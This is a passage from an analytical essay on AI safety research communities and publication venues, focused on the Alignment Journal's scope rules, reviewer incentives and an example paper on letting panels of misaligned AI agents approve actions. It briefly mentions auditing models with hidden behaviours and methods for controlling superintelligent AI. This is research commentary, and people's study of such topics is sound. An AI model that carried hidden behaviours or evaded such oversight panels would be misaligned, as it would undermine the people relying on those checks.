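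Workshop organisers could test fairly easily whether attending leads researchers to work with other communities. When a workshop has more suitable applicants than places, they could fill some places by lottery and, two years later, compare the applicants who won places with those who missed out. They would count new co-authors from other communities and check whether each group had adopted those communities' methods. There seems to be no published study of this kind for any AI safety meeting.

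The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its name covers both fields that Roytburg and Miller studied, but their collection of papers ends in 2025, too early to show whether the association has made a difference. Even if it has, it hasn't necessarily connected the four communities.

### What the Alignment Journal accepts

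The Alignment Journal is the most ambitious new venue, and its editors have published their rules in unusual detail. They describe alignment as inherently interdisciplinary and especially welcome papers that connect it with causal inference, decision theory, information theory, learning theory, statistical physics, the design of voting systems and markets, or moral philosophy. The journal's eight senior editors at launch include Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who studies how networks develop during training.

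But it is much choosier about methods than about disciplines. A submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they support or challenge such a claim. The editors will normally decline several kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers, including:

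- benchmark and dataset papers
- interpretability papers that report what was in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of a model's abilities or tendencies that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance
- "unprincipled" training techniques that the authors judge mainly by performance.

Applied to research described in earlier sections, these rules would probably have the following results. (The editors haven't judged any of these papers.)

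| Work | Community | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| *AxBench*, which compares steering and detection methods | Control and interpretability | Decline, as a benchmark |
| *AuditBench*, with its 56 models that have hidden behaviours | Verification | Decline, as a benchmark |
| The comparison of 23 steering methods by Yang and colleagues | Control | Decline, unless it had a theory of why steering causes side effects |
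| Makelov and colleagues' example of misleading activation patching | Interpretability | Review, as a counterexample to what a method claims to show |
| Gross and colleagues' proofs based on explanations | Interpretability and formal verification | Review |

Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders rarely improved on ordinary probes. Papers like theirs are the hardest case for the journal. Its editors want more negative results, including refutations of published results, but they also want claims that don't depend on particular models and datasets, and these tests mostly used a single model. Such comparisons have been among the most useful results of communities working in contact with each other, so it would be a pity if the journal excluded them.

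The rules also conflict with Biecek and colleagues' request for venues that publish analyses of individual models. The Alignment Journal's editors would generally decline an analysis that matters only for the model it studies. They make an exception of sorts for rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems, but an audit of a hospital's X-ray model would need another venue.

The editors have sensible reasons. They think machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and too little on long-term understanding, so a second venue for benchmark papers would add little. They hope the research will still apply to future, superintelligent systems that may be built quite differently from current ones. In their view, the statistical behaviour of models can bring insight, but a better benchmark score alone doesn't. They also want each paper to be the most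 valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, and they leave the rest to preprint sites and journals that check only for correctness.

The topics also depend on what the editors know, and the board will grow. For now, the journal is unlikely to review papers on human interaction with AI, cognitive science, security engineering, or the ethics, governance and social effects of AI. Experience with testing models is easier to find among the seven advisers, but they don't normally handle papers. One of them, Paul Christiano, started an independent effort to evaluate leading models.

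Editors of a shared venue still favor some methods, even when they want many disciplines. This journal may do a good job of connecting alignment researchers with mathematicians, economists and philosophers. It will do much less to connect the four communities, because most verification and control papers, and many interpretability and refinement papers, would need a theoretical claim to get in. This isn't a fault, since the journal was never meant to unite the four. But people who want a joint venue have to decide what they would reject, and any decision will suit some methods better than others.

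The Alignment Journal's founders acknowledge that a journal lacks a conference's in-person event, which strengthens a research community. They chose a journal because they want to publish continuously and to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, whereas conferences often draw reviewers from the people who submit papers. Outside reviewers should help catch missed comparisons, but they won't get to know the specialists whose work they review, as they might at a conference.

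Authors also can't publish the same paper in another journal or conference, although the editors will consider a substantially expanded version of a conference paper. A researcher whose next job depends on publishing at a well-known conference may not want to risk good work on a new journal. The Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting is easier to join because researchers can present a result there and still publish it in a specialist journal.

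To attract reviewers, the founders initially proposed paying $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week a review arrived before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper that arrived a week early would earn $600. The founders note that many government employees, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, can't accept such payments, though they could have the fee donated to charity. The institute's staff test advanced models, so the incentive is weakest for some of the people who know most about verification.

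The "reviewer abstract" is probably the most promising feature for outsiders. For each accepted paper, one reviewer writes a public guide to its strengths, its weaknesses, its relation to earlier work and the readers it would suit. An auditor could learn from a few paragraphs whether a theoretical paper matters for auditing and what to distrust in it. The founders tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, and offered reviewers $100 for each abstract. They had feared arguments between authors and reviewers, but there were very few.

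MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that *The Alignment Journal* was open to submissions from everyone. Authors had previously needed an invitation. At the time, the journal's home page listed four papers under review. Three were theoretical, and the fourth was a critical review of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, including interpretability, red teaming and steering. Only three of the nine reviewer places on these papers were filled.

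One of the theoretical papers, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, is a good example of what the editors are looking for. It asks when a person can safely let a panel of AI systems approve another system's actions, even if no member of the panel is fully aligned. Let $u_i$ be how much a proposed action would benefit panel member $i$ compared with a safe default, and $u_H$ how much it would benefit the person. In the simplest case, where every member must approve, the panel is safe if

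$$u_H = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i + r$$

where no $\lambda_i$ is negative and $r$ is never negative for any action the system could propose. If everyone approves, no $u_i$ is negative, so $u_H$ can't be negative either. For example, one member might care only about cost and another only about safety, while the person cares about both. The result would still hold if every current model disappeared. The paper also reports experiments with existing models, so the rules don't keep experimenters out entirely.

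Four papers from the journal's first weeks can't show what it will become, especially since the journal may have invited them. The founders plan to publish data about their decisions and reviewing. If they included the home field of each author and reviewer, other researchers could check in a few years whether the journal had kept its range of disciplines or narrowed as *Cognitive Science* did.
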